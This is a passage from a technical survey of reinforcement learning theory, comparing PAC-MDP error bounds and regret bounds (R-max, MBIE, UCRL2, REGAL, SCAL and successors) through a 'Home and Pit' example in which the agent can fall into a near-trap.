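Model-based Interval Estimation (MBIE) computes a confidence region around the observed rewards and transition frequencies, then plans for the most favourable MDP inside it. MoRmax is a version of R-max that keeps collecting new batches of samples and discards the old ones, which lets it use much smaller batches in MDPs with many states.

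The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the value of each expression for Home and Pit, with two actions in each state, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Algorithm | Source | Bound on the number of errors | Home and Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-max | Strehl and colleagues | N²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 8 × 10¹² |
| Delayed Q-learning | Strehl and colleagues | NA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
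| MBIE | Strehl and Littman | N²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 8 × 10¹² |
| MoRmax | Szita and Szepesvári | NA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Lattimore and Hutter, below | NA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁶ |

None of these expressions contains the return probability *e*, so the bounds are the same whether the Pit is a state the agent leaves at once, a near-trap or a trap.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012) prove the lower bound in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. For every algorithm, there is an MDP in which it makes at least this many errors, up to constants, with probability at least δ. They also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when each action has at most two possible next states, as in Home and Pit. Without that assumption, their upper bound is larger by roughly a factor of N. An earlier lower bound by Strehl and colleagues, of order NA/ε², applied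 only to a restricted class of algorithms.

Lattimore and Hutter's hard MDP has four states. In the decision state, every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except one, which is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The good state gives the maximum reward and the bad state the minimum, and both are "almost completely absorbing". The agent eventually leaves either one for a waiting state, where it spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average before facing the same decision again.

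The agent makes about A/(ε²(1 − γ)²) wrong choices before it can tell the best action from the others. Its actions in the waiting state don't matter, but steps there can still count as errors because V_alg(t) includes the wrong choice the agent will make later. These steps add the third factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The construction works because the agent keeps returning to the state where it makes the decision. If the good and bad states were completely absorbing, the agent would decide only once, and its errors would end soon afterwards. The hardest environments for a PAC-MDP learner therefore include near-traps, where it can repeat a serious mistake many times.

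### How the fall appears in the count

In Home and Pit with *e* = 0, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, an agent that tries the risky action on its first step has a sample complexity of 1. The best value from Home is 50, but the agent's behaviour is worth 0 because it gets no reward on that step or any later one, so the first step is an error. The agent is then in Pit, where the best possible value is also 0, so it acts optimally on every remaining step.

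The R-max agent in the earlier example, with *e* = 0.01 and ten tries per action, makes far more errors. Its first nine stays in Pit last about 100 steps each, and those steps also count as errors because the agent is going to take the risky action again. This gives about 900 errors in Pit alone. The agent then collects 0.5 per step at Home forever, while the agent with one error never collects anything.

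A fall can produce more than one error if the agent approaches it on a fixed schedule. Suppose the agent plays safe for a thousand steps and then takes the risky action. When j steps remain before the fall, its behaviour is worth 50 × 0.99^j less than the best policy. This loss is more than 1 for the last 390 steps, including the fall itself. Szita and Szepesvári mention a narrower count, which includes a step only if the action taken there is itself more than ε worse than the best one, so the scheduled fall is a single error. Neither count includes any step after the fall.

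The criterion ignores the size of an error, so a shortfall of 50 and a shortfall of 1.01 each add one to the count. It also ignores the drop in what the agent can still achieve. When the agent enters Pit, V*(s_t) falls from 50 to 0, and the agent is compared with the lower value from then on. If one action in Pit gave a reward of 0.1 and the other gave nothing, the guarantee would require the agent to find the better one after a limited number of errors. An agent that did so would satisfy the criterion as fully as one that had stayed at Home.

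### Measuring losses instead of counting errors

Strehl and Littman wanted a measure based on the rewards that the agent actually receives, so they used its average loss. For a run of H steps, this is the mean of the losses at each step, where the loss at step t is V*(s_t) minus the discounted reward that the agent collects from t until the end of the run. Averaging the discounted return over all visited states wouldn't have given a new criterion, because maximising that average amounts to maximising the average reward per step.

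An algorithm with low sample complexity provably also has low average loss. If its sample complexity is at most C, then at most C steps are errors, and each error loses at most 1/(1 − γ). Over a run much longer than C/(ε(1 − γ)), these errors add a negligible amount to the average loss. The remaining steps lose at most ε each in expectation, and random fluctuations also average out over a long run.

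The same averaging makes the loss from falling into the trap look small over a long run. When *e* = 0 and the agent takes the risky action first, the loss is 50 on the first step and 0 on all later ones, so the average loss is 50/H, or 0.01 over 5,000 steps.

An agent that always plays safe gets a worse score, about 0.99, because V* includes rewards that come after the run ends. The agent at Home has no time to collect these rewards, while the agent in Pit has none to miss. Strehl and Littman correct for the cut-off in their proofs by adding the value of the state that the agent reaches after a fixed number of further steps. The safe agent then has no loss, but the trapped agent's average loss still tends to zero as the run gets longer.

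Their experiments use another measure, the total reward over the first 5,000 steps, which would reflect all the reward the agent loses in that time by falling into a trap. However, one of the two test environments, RiverSwim, contains no trap, so it would not reveal the difference between these measures. RiverSwim is a row of six states in which the agent can swim in either direction, though one way is much slower.

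Regret can also be defined for discounted MDPs by summing V*(s_t) − V_alg(t) over all steps of the agent's own path, and this sum does reflect the size of the fall. An agent that takes the risky action first has a regret of 50. One that takes it on schedule after a long safe period has a regret of nearly 5,000, because the shortfall accumulates over the steps before the fall. But the total stops growing once the agent is in Pit, whereas undiscounted regret keeps growing forever.

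The fall counts for even less under a variant that compares each reward with (1 − γ)V*(s_t). This benchmark is 0.5 at Home and 0 in Pit, so the whole fall adds only 0.5.

Uniform-PAC bounds address a different weakness of the PAC-MDP criterion, which is that an algorithm given ε in advance may go on losing slightly less than ε forever. A uniform-PAC algorithm has to limit the number of errors for every ε at the same time, so its behaviour must converge to the optimum. In the usual episodic setting, the agent begins a new episode after a fixed number of steps, and the bound counts the episodes in which its policy's value from the start of the episode is more than ε below the optimum.

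With episodes of 100 steps, an agent that immediately takes the risky action loses 50 points, and the episode counts as an error for every ε below 50. The next episode begins at Home, so the damage from any mistake is limited to one episode. This is equivalent to Fiechter's reset button, except that the reset happens automatically after every 100 steps. If we keep the uniform condition but apply it to a single endless run, with the agent compared from its current state, the trapped agent again satisfies it, because its shortfall in Pit is zero, which is below every positive ε.

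### The case for a moving benchmark

Only the measures that keep comparing the agent with what it could have had from Home include the full loss from an irreversible fall. Strehl and Littman argue that an agent cannot meet such a benchmark. In their example, which is similar to Brafman and Tennenholtz's, the first action takes the agent to one of two separate sets of states, one with generally high rewards and the other with generally low rewards.

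Two versions of this environment, with the good and bad sides swapped, make the argument precise. The learner's first choice can't depend on which version it is in, so in at least one of them it chooses wrongly with probability at least one half. No algorithm can therefore come close to the best value attainable from the start with 95% probability in each version. The same reasoning rules out sublinear regret when traps are possible.

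This is a good reason not to demand near-optimal value from the start in every MDP. But the moving benchmark may not measure everything we want to know about a learner, because agents often have some information about what is dangerous. Later work on safe exploration, for example, lets an agent use analogies between states to avoid dangerous actions it has never tried.

The theorem of Strehl and colleagues already allows simpler information of this kind. Their algorithms can start from an admissible heuristic, a table of upper bounds on the value of each action in each state. If an action's upper bound is more than ε below the value of the best action in that state, R-max will, with high probability, never take that action.

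Suppose that *e* = 0 and someone tells the agent that the risky action is worth at most 40. This limit is loose, since the action's true value is 0, but the agent still stays at Home because playing safe is worth 50. The bound for R-max is proportional to the number of state-action pairs that the heuristic doesn't rule out, which drops from four to three. The information therefore lowers the bound on errors by a quarter, even though it keeps the agent from losing all 50 points of value.

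## UCRL2 and the diameter (2006 to 2010, with later refinements)

Undiscounted regret keeps growing after the agent falls into a trap, whereas the PAC-MDP criterion may count the fall as a single error. Auer and colleagues illustrate the difference with the extreme case of a discount factor of zero. Strehl and Littman measure regret along the agent's own path, so an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret by their definition, even if it never reaches the states with the best rewards.

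The older guarantees give weak regret bounds. E3 and R-max need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 1/ε³ to reduce the average shortfall to ε. After T steps, the shortfall is then about T^(−1/3) per step, and the regret is of order T^(2/3) at best.

In 2006, Auer and Ortner proved in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* that the expected regret of their algorithm UCRL (upper confidence reinforcement learning) grows only logarithmically in T. They assumed that every policy reaches every state from every other, a condition they called unichain, though this report uses the term recurrent. They defined the mixing time as the longest expected travel time from one state to another, over all pairs of states and all policies.

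The proof uses this assumption to show that the agent soon corrects a bad policy. UCRL follows a suboptimal policy only while its estimates for the policy's action in some state are imprecise. Since every policy keeps visiting every state, the agent reaches that state with probability at least one half within any period of twice the mixing time. It then takes the action, which improves its estimates.

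In Home and Pit this mixing time is infinite for every *e* because the safe policy never visits Pit. Auer and Ortner conjectured that a slightly modified algorithm would also have logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs. They also asked whether the fastest policy for reaching each state, which is the one that defines the diameter, could replace the slowest.

### How UCRL2 works

Auer and colleagues presented UCRL2 in 2008 and published the full analysis in 2010. The algorithm takes the states, the actions and a confidence parameter δ as input, but not the diameter. From here on, S is the number of states (N in the previous sections) and A is still the number of actions.

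UCRL2 divides the run into episodes of varying length and keeps one policy throughout each. At the start of an episode, at step t, it computes the average reward and the transition frequencies for every action in every state. It then forms the set of plausible MDPs, which are those that satisfy two conditions for every state s and action a, where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s (or 1 if it never has):

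|plausible mean reward − observed average| ≤ √( 7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2 n(s, a)) )

‖plausible transition probabilities − observed frequencies‖₁ ≤ √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / n(s, a) )

The distance in the second condition is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, so it is at most 2. The logarithms are natural.

UCRL2 looks for the policy and the plausible MDP that together give the highest gain. It finds them by extended value iteration, which treats the whole set as one MDP in which the agent chooses an action and also chooses, from the plausible values, where the action leads. Starting from u₀(s) = 0 in every state, it repeats

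u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r⁺(s, a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s') u_i(s') ]

where r⁺(s, a) is the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum is easy to compute. The algorithm raises the probability of the state with the highest value by half the allowed distance, and takes the same amount away from the states with the lowest values. It stops when the increase from u_i to u_{i+1} is nearly equal in all states, to within 1/√t. That common increase is close to the optimistic gain, and the maximising actions form the policy for the episode.

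Suppose *e* = 0.001, δ = 0.05, and the agent has tried one action in Pit 10,000 times by step 20,000. The allowed distance is then 0.2. If the observed frequency of leaving is 0.001, UCRL2 plans as if the probability of leaving were 0.101, which would make the expected time to return home about 10 steps instead of 1,000.

The episode ends once the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. Frequent policy changes would increase regret, because the agent may need time after each change to reach the states where the new policy does well. This doubling rule limits the number of episodes to S × A × log₂(8T/(SA)), which is about 84 for Home and Pit over a million steps.

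### From the confidence sets to the regret bound

Auer and colleagues prove that in any MDP with finite diameter D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies, for every T > 1,

regret after T steps ≤ 34 × D × S × √( A × T × log(T/δ) )

The proof first replaces random rewards with their means, which adds a term of order √(T log(T/δ)). It then sets aside the episodes in which the true MDP is outside the plausible set. The probability that the true MDP is outside the set at step t is below δ/(15t⁶), and with high probability these episodes add at most √T to the regret.

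In the other episodes the true MDP is plausible, so the optimistic gain g⁺ is at least the true optimal gain, apart from the small planning error. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the optimistic model overestimates what the agent earns. If v(s) is the number of visits to s during the episode and r(s) the true mean reward of the action the policy takes there, this amount is

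Σ v(s) [ g⁺ − r(s) ]

When extended value iteration stops, its values satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimistic model almost exactly:

g⁺ − r⁺(s) ≈ Σ p⁺(s'|s) u(s') − u(s)

Here p⁺ stands for the optimistic transition probabilities under the episode's policy. Substituting this for g⁺, and then adding and subtracting the true transition probabilities p, splits the regret of the episode into three sums:

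- reward error: Σ v(s) [ r⁺(s) − r(s) ]
- transition error: Σ v(s) Σ [ p⁺(s'|s) − p(s'|s) ] u(s')
- movement: Σ v(s) [ Σ p(s'|s) u(s') − u(s) ]

The reward error on each step is at most twice the width of the confidence interval.

The movement sum adds up the differences between the value of each state on the agent's path and the expected value of the next. Within an episode these differences cancel, except for the values of the first and last states and the random gaps between the actual and expected value of each next state. If the values u differ by at most D, the first and last states contribute at most D per episode, and the random gaps contribute a term of order D√(T log(T/δ)) over the whole run.

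The transition error gives the largest term. Both p⁺ and p are within the allowed distance of the observed frequencies, so they are at most twice that distance apart. Adding a constant to all the values u changes nothing, because probabilities sum to 1, so we can centre them to lie between −D/2 and D/2. A step in a state whose action the agent had tried n times before the episode then adds at most

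2 × √( 14 S log(2AT/δ) / n ) × D/2 = D × √( 14 S log(2AT/δ) / n )

Auer and colleagues then sum 1/√n over all steps. Because no count more than doubles within an episode, the sum for one state and action is at most (√2 + 1) times the square root of its final count. The total over all S × A pairs is largest when the agent has tried each pair equally often, so it is at most (√2 + 1)√(SAT). Multiplying this by D√(14 S log(2AT/δ)) gives a bound of order D × S × √(AT log(T/δ)). One factor of √S comes from the width of the confidence sets and the other from spreading the tries over all the states. Adding the remaining terms and rounding up gives the constant 34.

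### The step that needs a way back

Everything above relies on one inequality, which holds at every iteration of the planning procedure as long as the true MDP is plausible:

max over s of u_i(s) − min over s of u_i(s) ≤ D

The value u_i(s) is the most reward the agent could expect in i steps from s if it could also choose among plausible transitions. The inequality follows in the same way as the bound on the optimal bias span. Because the true MDP is plausible, the planner can choose any of its transitions, including those on its fastest route from the least valuable state to the most valuable one. An agent that followed this route and then chose optimally from there would miss at most D of the i rewards on average.

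The agent doesn't have to know this route or ever follow it. Its existence limits how much a mistaken belief about transitions can cost.

Home and Pit shows what happens without it. Let x be the optimistic probability of leaving Pit, and suppose the agent already knows all the rewards. The planner's Bellman equation in Pit makes Home worth 0.5/x more than Pit. The true probability is *e*, so the transition error on each step in Pit is

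(x − *e*) × 0.5/x

As the confidence set shrinks, *x* approaches *e*. If *e* is above zero, the error goes to zero. If *e* = 0, the expression equals 0.5 however small *x* is, because Home appears more valuable by comparison as the imagined exit becomes less likely. The regret then grows by 0.5 per step forever. Auer and Ortner had already pointed out that no amount of data can refute a belief that some transition is possible but very rare.

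*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) treats the inequality as central to this type of analysis and tightens it by counting only the reward the agent misses on the way. If every action in Pit gave a reward of 0.4, the journey home at *e* = 0.001 would still take 1,000 steps, but the agent would miss 600 in reward relative to the maximum of 1 per step.

The argument also requires only a route to the state with the highest value, whereas the diameter covers routes between all pairs of states. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this in problems where the agent must reach a goal repeatedly. The ordinary diameter may be infinite in these problems, but the same bound holds when the longest expected travel time to the goal replaces it.

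### A lower bound of order √(DSAT)

Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the diameter in general. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S and any T of at least D × S × A, some MDP with these parameters forces an expected regret of at least

0.015 × √(DSAT)

The hard MDP consists of about S/2 two-state pieces, connected in a tree so that the agent can travel between them. In each piece, one state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, and the agent moves from either to the other with probability 4/D per step. It therefore stays in each state for D/4 steps on average and earns about 0.5 per step. In only one of the pieces, one action in the unrewarded state has a slightly higher probability of leading to the rewarded state, 4/D + ε. Any of roughly SA/4 actions could be this better one.

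The proof sets ε to about (1/5)√(SA/(DT)). To detect an advantage this small, the agent would have to try a candidate on the order of (4/D)/ε² times, which is 100T/(SA). Trying every candidate that often would take about 25T steps, but the run lasts only T. Without the better action, the agent loses about εD/16 per step, which adds up to a constant times √(DSAT) over the run.

This MDP has no state like Pit. The unrewarded states are no harder to leave than the rewarded ones, and the agent loses reward because evidence accumulates slowly, not because one action is disastrous. The bound concerns the worst MDP with a given diameter, so it does not imply that every MDP with a large diameter is hard. It also does not cover Home and Pit, which has only two states and two actions.

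### Closing the gap

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), ignoring constants and logarithms. Auer and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right powers of D and S, and later work mostly supports this conjecture.

UCRL2's analysis multiplies each transition error by the full range of values, as if every step could lead to the best or the worst state. In Pit, with *e* = 0.001, the next state is nearly always Pit again. Home is worth 500 more, but the variance of the next state's value is only 0.001 × 0.999 × 500², or about 250, so its standard deviation is about 16. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses confidence intervals that depend on the observed variance. It also replaces the worst-case inequalities in the proof with variance-based ones and centres the values separately for each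 state. The resulting variant, UCRL2B, has a regret of order √(DΓSAT) plus a term of order D²S²A, where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. Without constants and logarithms, the second term is the larger of the two in Home and Pit for the first 8 billion steps.

Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, claim to remove the remaining factor with an algorithm, UCRL-V, that places a separate confidence bound on the probability of every subset of next states. If a transition has never occurred in n tries, UCRL-V allows it a probability of order 1/n, while UCRL2 may allow √(S/n). UCRL-V also ends episodes earlier than UCRL2, when the proportional increases in all the counts add up to 1.

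Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) report in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that UCRL2 and its variants go through a long initial phase in simple test environments before they learn anything useful. Their algorithm, UCRL3, uses tighter confidence intervals and ignores very unlikely transitions when it plans, which shortened this phase about tenfold in their experiments. Its regret bound uses a local diameter for each state, which is the longest of the fastest travel times between the states reachable from it in one step. A remote near-trap enlarges the local diameters only of the states next to it, but the bound also includes the ordinary diameter.

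The table leaves out constants, logarithms and smaller terms. The last column gives the factor that multiplies √T for Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001.

| Algorithm | Source | Leading term | Factor for Home and Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Auer and colleagues | DS√(AT) | 2,828 |
| UCRL3 | Bourel and colleagues | D√T plus a term in the local diameters | 1,089 |
| UCRL2B | Fruit and colleagues | √(DΓSAT) | 89 |
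| UCRL-V | Tossou and colleagues | √(DSAT) | 63 |

All of these algorithms are optimistic, but the diameter also appears in bounds for posterior sampling, which draws a random MDP that fits the data and acts as if it were the true one. Bourel and colleagues note that a 2017 bound for this method had to be corrected, and that the corrected bound is again of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors.

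### Logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs

The bounds so far hold for the worst MDP of a given size. For a fixed MDP, regret can grow much more slowly with T. Auer and colleagues show that UCRL2's expected regret is at most 34² × D²S²A × log(T)/g plus a constant, where g is the difference in gain between the best policy and the next best. This largely confirms the 2006 conjecture, but for Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001 the coefficient of log(T) is about 18 billion.

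*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* gives an algorithm whose regret in every communicating MDP M is K(M) log(T) plus terms that grow more slowly. Boone and Maillard proved a lower bound showing that K(M) is the smallest possible coefficient for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every such MDP.

K(M) is the least regret an agent can incur while gathering enough evidence to rule out every confusing MDP. A confusing MDP has different optimal policies from M but is identical to M wherever M's optimal policies keep returning, so an agent that only plays optimally in M would never notice the difference.

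For Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001, suppose each reward is randomly 0 or 1, with the means given before. In one confusing MDP, the risky action has a mean reward slightly above 0.75, leads to Pit with probability 0.0005, and otherwise keeps the agent at Home, which makes it just better than playing safe. In the real MDP, the action gives no reward and leads to Pit. That outcome has a probability of about 0.25 × 0.0005, or 1 in 8,000, in the confusing MDP, so a single trip is strong evidence against it. Reducing its likelihood to 1/T takes log(T)/log(8,000) trips, or about three when T is 270 billion. Each trip loses 500.5 in reward, so K(M) is at least 500.5/log(8,000), about 56.

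As *e* approaches zero, the regret from a trip grows like 0.5/*e*, while the evidence from it grows only like log(1/*e*), so K(M) is unbounded. The calculation is also asymptotic, and at realistic values of T the slower-growing terms may well dominate.

K(M) is also discontinuous, so it can differ greatly between two nearly identical MDPs. An agent therefore can't just plug its estimates into the formula, and the algorithm uses a smoothed version that it can estimate from data. The algorithm also has to keep visiting every state and action that some optimal policy keeps using forever. If every policy reached every state, this would happen without special effort. In the two-room example, if staying is equally good in both rooms, the agent has to cross between them deliberately.

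### When the bound becomes informative

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret after T steps can never exceed T. UCRL2's bound improves on this only when 34 × D × S × √(AT log(T/δ)) is below T, or

T > 34² × D² × S² × A × log(T/δ)

With S = A = 2, D = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 9.25 × 10⁹ × log(20T), and the two sides are equal at about 2.7 × 10¹¹ steps. At one step per second, this takes about 8,600 years. If the optimal gain is known to be 0.5, the trivial bound is 0.5T, and the theorem improves on it only after about 1.1 × 10¹² steps.

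| *e* | Diameter | Expected cost of one trip into Pit | Steps before the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 | 2.3 × 10⁹ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0 | infinite | 0.5 per step, forever | never |

The required time grows with the square of the diameter. A better order of growth doesn't necessarily help at this scale, because constants matter too. Tossou and colleagues' bound has a leading constant of 1,024, and for *e* = 0.001 it falls below T only after about 2.9 × 10¹² steps, ten times as many as the UCRL2 bound needs.

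A bound above T is vacuous because it allows the agent to lose everything, but the agent may still be doing well. UCRL2's confidence sets give a rough estimate of the agent's loss when *e* = 0.001. While the allowed distance for the risky action's transitions is at least 2, the plausible set contains an MDP in which that action keeps the agent at Home. This holds until the agent has taken the action about 7 log(80t) times, or 215 times at step 2.7 × 10¹¹. At that point, the action's highest plausible reward is still about 0.7, which is better than playing safe, even though every trip has given no reward and ended in Pit.

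The agent may take the action up to twice that often, because it keeps a policy until a count doubles. It therefore makes between 200 and 450 trips and loses 100,000 to 225,000 points in total, so the bound is more than a million times too high. The loss is far more than it would be for three trips, but it is small compared with the 135 billion points that an agent that knew the MDP would have collected in the same time.

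With *e* = 0 the agent fails. At first UCRL2 considers a reward of 1 plausible for every action. Even if it breaks ties in favour of the safe action, the highest reward it considers plausible for that action drops below 1 by step 257, and it takes the risky one. By step 2.7 × 10¹¹ it has lost about 135 billion points. Up to that step the theorem guarantees no more at *e* = 0.001 than at *e* = 0, although the agent loses almost nothing in the first case and almost everything in the second.

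Even in an MDP that the theorem covers, an agent can also fail over any realistic lifetime. With *e* = 10⁻⁹, the first stay in Pit lasts a billion steps on average. UCRL2 will spend nearly all of its first billion steps there, and its regret bound drops below T only after about 5 × 10²³ steps.

The diameter can also be large for reasons unrelated to mistakes, because it grows when states are hard to reach as well as when they are hard to leave. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) studies a processor with a queue of jobs that have deadlines. The state is the number of jobs in the queue, and the agent chooses the processor's speed to balance energy use against missed deadlines. The queue rarely fills up, because waiting jobs expire and, in the paper's model, fewer new ones arrive as the queue gets longer. With S states, the diameter is therefore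 at least of order S^(S−2), which is about 10²³ for S = 20.

UCRL2's general bound is useless at that size, but Anselmi and colleagues prove that a slightly modified UCRL2 has regret of order √(E₂AT), up to logarithmic factors. E₂ depends on how often the queue reaches each length when the processor is idle, and it stays bounded however many states there are. Long queues are rare and hardly affect the average reward, so the agent doesn't need to learn much about them. The modified algorithm is, however, told in advance which transitions are possible.

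*Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (2019) analyses UCRL2 in MDPs where the next state has the same distribution whatever the agent does. If one state comes up once in a thousand steps, the diameter is 1,000, but UCRL2's regret is about what its bound would give for a diameter of 1.

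## Replacing the diameter by the bias span (2009 to 2026)

The diameter overstates how hard some environments are to learn because it depends on the number of steps needed to move between states but not on rewards. If every action in every state gives the same reward, no choice matters, and the bias span is 0 even if some state takes a million steps to reach.

For a less extreme case, suppose Home has a "search" action in place of the risky one. Searching gives no reward and takes the agent to an Attic with probability *e*; otherwise the agent stays at Home. In the Attic the agent can collect a reward of 1, which takes it back to Home. With *e* = 0.001 the diameter is 1,000, the same as in Home and Pit, because the agent needs that many searches on average to find the Attic. But being in the Attic is worth only 0.5 more than being at Home, so the span is 0.5, compared with 500 in Home and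 Pit.

If the agent's actions affect only its immediate rewards, the bias span can be zero, but the agent still has to find the best action in each state. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this alone can cause regret of order √(SAT), and therefore treats any span below 1 as 1.

### REGAL

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, which they first presented in 2009, proved a regret bound that contains the span instead of the diameter. Their algorithm works like UCRL2, except that instead of the plausible MDP with the highest gain it chooses the plausible MDP M′ that maximises

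g(M′) − C × span(M′)

where g(M′) is the optimal gain and C is a positive number. The penalty makes the agent less optimistic about models in which some states are far better than others.

The proof shows how large the penalty should be. As with UCRL2, most of the regret comes from errors in the transition probabilities. Over an episode of ℓ steps these errors cost at most E × span(M′), where E adds up the confidence widths of the actions the agent takes. The true MDP M was also a candidate, so M′ must score at least as well. The regret of the episode is therefore at most about

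E × span(M′) − C × ℓ × [ span(M′) − span(M) ]

If C equals E/ℓ, the terms with span(M′) cancel and only E × span(M) remains. Summing this over all episodes gives a bound of order span(M) × S × √(AT log(AT/δ)).

The agent cannot compute the right C at the start of an episode because E depends on the actions it will take during that episode. Bartlett and Tewari therefore proposed a second version, REGAL.C, which needs an upper bound H on the true span. It picks the MDP with the highest gain among the plausible MDPs whose span is at most H. Its regret is of order H × S × √(AT), up to logarithmic factors.

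They also linked the span to travel times. The one-way diameter is the longest expected travel time to the state with the highest bias, if the agent always takes the fastest route. With rewards between 0 and 1,

span ≤ one-way diameter ≤ diameter

The first inequality follows from the same argument that bounds the span by the diameter, because that argument uses only a route to the best state. Both inequalities can be very loose. In an example close to theirs, the first state gives a reward of 0.99, and each step there has a 1% chance of taking the agent to a second state. The second state gives a reward of 1, and the agent never leaves it. The span is 1, the one-way diameter is 100 and the diameter is infinite.

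### SCAL and its cap

Nobody knows an efficient way to search REGAL.C's constrained set of MDPs. Fruit and colleagues suspect the search may not even be well defined. Some MDPs in the set may have an optimal gain that depends on the starting state, and both gain and span can jump when a transition probability changes slightly, so the set may contain no best MDP.

Their algorithm SCAL (2018) leaves the set of plausible MDPs almost unchanged and limits the values that the planner computes. If L is the optimistic update in UCRL2's extended value iteration, SCAL uses

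u_{i+1}(s) = min{ L u_i(s), H + min over s' of L u_i(s') }

After each iteration, SCAL's planner caps every value at H above the lowest one. It then looks for a policy, which may randomize over actions, that produces the capped values. To ensure that the iteration converges, SCAL gives every action in the model a tiny probability of leading to one fixed state. It also lets the planner use lower rewards than the data suggest, which guarantees that a suitable policy exists. The regret is of order H × √(ΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors, when H is at least 1 and at least the true span.

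The Attic example shows the effect of the cap. Suppose the agent knows all the rewards but not whether it can stay in the Attic and collect 1 on every step. An optimistic planner assumes it can. If the planner also assumes a search succeeds with probability *x*, the Attic appears to be worth 1/*x* more than Home. A search looks worth *x* × 1/*x* = 1, which is better than the 0.5 from playing safe however small *x* is. With a cap of H = 1, a search looks worth at most *x*, so the agent stops searching once *x* falls below 0.5. With UCRL2's confidence sets and δ = 0.05, it stops after about 510 searches in a run of a million steps. Without the cap, the agent has to find the Attic often enough to learn that it can't stay there, and each find takes 1,000 searches on average.

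Fruit and colleagues tested this in an environment with three states, one of which the agent could reach only with a small probability. The span was about 1 and the diameter about 200. When they varied the diameter, UCRL2's regret after 25 million steps grew in proportion to it. SCAL had lower regret than UCRL2 at every cap they tried, and the smallest cap gave the lowest regret. When they made the remote state impossible to reach, UCRL2's regret grew linearly with the number of steps, while SCAL still found the optimal policy.

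However, a cap below the true span can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent really could stay in the Attic. The span is then 1,000, but an agent with a cap of 1 still gives up after about 510 searches and earns 0.5 per step instead of 1. Fruit and colleagues say that when the cap is too low, SCAL converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, which can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. They prove no regret bound for this case.

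In Home and Pit, Home is worth g/*e* more than Pit under any policy with gain g, so capping the bias span at H limits the gain to at most H × *e*. With *e* = 0.001 and H = 5, the best policy that satisfies the constraint earns 0.005 per step and spends about 99% of its time in Pit, because it keeps returning there. SCAL may avoid this in practice because its planner can also meet the constraint by assuming lower rewards at Home, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

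### Doing without the bound

Fruit and colleagues remark in their 2018 work on non-communicating MDPs that an accurate bound H on the span may be no easier to obtain than a well-designed state space.

Bartlett and Tewari's third algorithm, REGAL.D, was meant to need no bound on the span. It divides each episode into sub-episodes with planned lengths of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and sets the penalty C in proportion to one over the square root of the planned length. Their theorem gives a regret of order span × √(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. Fruit and colleagues reported "a major flaw" in the proof, which puts the theorem in doubt.

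One gap in the proof is that it treats every sub-episode as running to its planned length, although a sub-episode can end earlier if the agent has taken some action often enough. If it ends after a quarter of the planned steps, the penalty is only half the size required to cancel the transition error. Even a corrected proof would leave a practical obstacle, since nobody knows how to solve REGAL.D's planning problem efficiently either.

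Estimating the span first doesn't work in general. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* proves this with two almost identical MDPs. In the first, the optimal policy has a gain of 1/2 and a span of 1/2. In the second, a tiny change in rewards makes a different policy optimal, with a slightly higher gain and a span that can be a hundred times as large. The smaller the change, the more samples an agent needs to detect it, so no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on the span.

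### The best possible rate

The lower bound of order √(DSAT) from Auer and colleagues also holds with the span in place of D, because the span and D differ only by a constant factor in the hard MDP used to prove it. The regret upper bounds for REGAL.C and SCAL are well above this lower bound.

Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, were the first to match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with a regret of order √(H × SAT). They observed that if the agent knew the optimal bias of every state, learning would reduce to a separate choice among actions in each state, without the extra factor of √S. The agent doesn't know the bias, but it can estimate differences in bias from its own trajectories. If it acts optimally, the expected total of reward minus gain on the way from s to s' is h(s) − h(s'). For example,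 an agent that climbs out of Pit in 1,000 steps without reward collects 500 less than the gain over those steps, which matches the true difference in bias at *e* = 0.001.

A real agent sometimes acts badly and doesn't know the gain. Zhang and Ji show that the errors from both stay small enough as long as the agent's total regret is no worse than REGAL.C's. But the estimates improve only as the agent makes more trips between the two states, so it has to fall into Pit repeatedly to learn how much worse Pit is than Home.

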